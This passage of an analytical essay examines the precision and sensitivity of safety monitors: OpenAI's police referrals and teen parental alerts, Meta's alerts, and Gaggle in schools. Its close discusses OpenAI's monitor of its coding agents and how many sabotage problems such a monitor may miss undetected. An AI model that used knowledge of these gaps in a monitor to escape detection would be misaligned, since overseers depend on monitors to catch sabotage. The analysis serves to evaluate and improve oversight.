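OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. The first is about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. The man was released from custody after 54 days but had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that investigators received only the messages he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The second report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

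The intervention in the Brazilian case may have prevented a murder, but the alert can't yet be clearly labelled as true. Even a conviction would show only that the man had broken the law, not that he would have carried out an attack. If an intervention prevents an attack, there is also no attack to confirm that the alert was correct. The lawyer's objection also matters for labelling, because a reviewer who reads only half of a conversation may judge it differently from one who reads all of it.

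OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. In its announcement, the company promises "relevant data" but doesn't commit to any particular measure, such as the number of mistaken referrals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that the announcement doesn't define the warning signs of violence that will make ChatGPT respond more cautiously. The announcement also doesn't give the number of accounts the company has banned.

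Other safety programmes publish larger counts that also don't show how many of the reports were correct. Meta made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year because of Facebook and Instagram posts that suggested a risk of suicide, according to Social Media Today. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child abuse.

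Companies sometimes disclose a relative improvement in precision. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a new detector for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partner organisations, it flagged 48% fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones. Precision therefore rose by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. That could be a rise from 5% to about 10% or from 50% to 96%. Reviewers would save nearly half their work in either case, but in the first they would still spend most of their time on false alarms.

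### Alerts to parents

Meta and OpenAI also send alerts to parents who have linked their accounts with a teenager's. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) explains that people review every chat the company's AI flags before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent and accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary. Instagram, which Meta owns, also has a simpler alert. It depends on repeated searches for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm, Ortutay reports in *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms*. This is close to a keyword detector with a threshold above one match.

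Meta's preference for alerting in doubtful cases applies only to chats its AI has already flagged. If the AI flagged half of the chats in which a teenager was at risk, reviewers who sent an alert every time would still miss the other half. The policy therefore shows how Meta weighs false alerts against missed ones at the review stage, but it is weak evidence about how many at-risk teenagers the system misses.

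ChatGPT's alerts also go through human review. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that full-time employees check all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, with a target of one hour. The article covers an outside test of the system by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute, which makes a bias against OpenAI somewhat less likely.

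Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports a main test in which testers sent 450 prompts from a single account for an invented 13-year-old. The linked parent received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating, each within an hour of the tests on that topic. In an earlier round, before OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026, 990 prompts also produced two alerts. One arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it.

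The system's two alerts should be counted by topic rather than as a sensitivity of 0.4% across 450 prompts. Child psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource such as a hotline, and a parent doesn't need 251 messages to learn that a child is in danger. The alerts did warn the parent about both suicide and eating problems. However, the system sent no further alerts as the conversations on those subjects continued, and neither alert gave the time of the conversation, so a parent would have had trouble judging how urgent it was.

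The second test used a better unit, the account. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and played one of four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges, but none produced an alert. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than the severity of one conversation.

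OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Marketplace that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). It had told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. An OpenAI representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the delay comes from identity checks that prevent a stranger from posing as the parent. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and some for less, and stood by its conclusion.

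The number of accounts in each group matters a great deal. If 12 accounts were fully active and none produced an alert, the true share of such conversations that lead to an alert could be as high as about 26%. If only four were active, it could be as high as 60%. Either would be a poor result for explicit talk of suicide, but in the second case the system could still catch more of these conversations than it misses.

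The explanation about account history is also uncertain, because the tests can't separate the effect of a long history from that of a paid account or an older link. The accounts that produced alerts were paid and had been linked for weeks, while the new accounts were on ChatGPT's free tier. A better test would use only paid, long-linked accounts and give half of them a history of sensitive conversations and the other half a history of homework.

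OpenAI also told Common Sense Media that a technical issue may have delayed messages, according to Engadget. If so, the detector may have worked while delivery failed. That distinction matters for fixing the system, but the parent would have missed the warning either way. Common Sense Media had already asked, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system fails to send them.

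### Monitoring software in schools

Schools have used similar monitors for years, and public records sometimes show what happened to the alerts. Gaggle, one of the most common products, uses AI to scan what students write and store on school accounts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle flagged in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, so the precision was a little over one third.

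More than 200 of the roughly 800 false alarms came from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The keyword detector made the same mistake with the security lesson. Gaggle also flagged a photography class for nudity and automatically deleted the students' pictures, but backup copies showed the alarm was false.

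A precision of about 35% is much higher than the imagined monitor's 0.9%, probably mainly because distress among teenagers is far more common than sabotage by AI agents. Precision also depends on what counts as a real issue. Officials in Lawrence said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If 50 of the 1,200 alerts were for such threats, and only those counted as real issues, the precision would be about 4%.

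In December 2023, soon after the district introduced Gaggle, the superintendent said that employees had been unprepared and overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. A workload like this can make reviewers less careful. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, but nobody can tell from the alert records whether the new settings also hid real problems.

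The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, a district with more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. That is about 10 a month, compared with 120 a month in Lawrence. The two districts may count alerts at different stages of review, so the gap doesn't show that Polk had fewer false alarms.

Polk's alerts led authorities to hospitalise students for mental health examinations without consent in 72 cases. These were about 15% of the alerts, but the precision could be higher or lower, because some of the other students may have been in real danger and received other help, and some of the 72 may not have needed the hospital. An attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told the Associated Press that many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

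What a school does with an alert can matter more than the detector. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican joked in a message that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message and police arrested her the same morning. She spent the night in jail, according to her mother, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the software as intended. A state law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves staff almost no room to consider the context. Tennessee's threshold for police referral was therefore close to zero, whereas OpenAI had set a high threshold and missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

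### Why these figures don't give sensitivity

The table collects the main disclosures. "Not given" means that the account named in the second column contains no such figure.

| Monitor | Account | Traces read | Alerts or referrals | Share true | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding agents | IT Brief UK | Tens of millions | About 1,000 moderate, none at the highest level | Not given | Rate not measurable so far |
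| OpenAI's police referrals | Rijo | Not given | Over 200 in a quarter | Not given | Not given |
| The Tumbler Ridge accounts | O’Leary | Not given | One account flagged and banned | Not given | That account not referred, a second not found |
| ChatGPT's parental alerts | Common Sense Media | 450 prompts from one test account | 2 | Both matched the topic | No alerts for over a dozen new accounts (disputed) |
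| Meta's emergency referrals | Social Media Today | Not given | Over 19,000 in a year | Not given | Not given |
| Gaggle in Lawrence | Lurye | Not given | Over 1,200 in ten months | A little over a third | Not given |

Calculating sensitivity requires knowing how many problems raised no alert, and none of the counts from live traffic include that number. Gaggle's figures for Lawrence, the most complete for live traffic, include about 400 true alerts over ten months. The software's sensitivity would be 80% if it missed 100 troubled students in that time and 9% if it missed 4,000, but the alerts and the officials' verdicts on them would be the same in both cases.

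The Tumbler Ridge case proves that OpenAI's referral process doesn't catch every future attacker, but one known miss isn't enough to determine whether the process catches nearly all of them or hardly any.

Common Sense Media's tests differ in starting from known cases, which lets the testers count misses directly. If nobody disputed the setup, the dozen new accounts would give a rough estimate of sensitivity to scripted, explicit crises among new users. They still wouldn't measure sensitivity to distress in real teenagers, who may hint at it over months.

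Even OpenAI, which holds all the records of its coding agents, would find it hard to learn from reading them how many problems its monitor missed. Suppose the monitor missed about 1,000 problems among 20 to 90 million trajectories, roughly the number of moderate alerts it raised. People would have to read between 60,000 and 270,000 random trajectories without alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.
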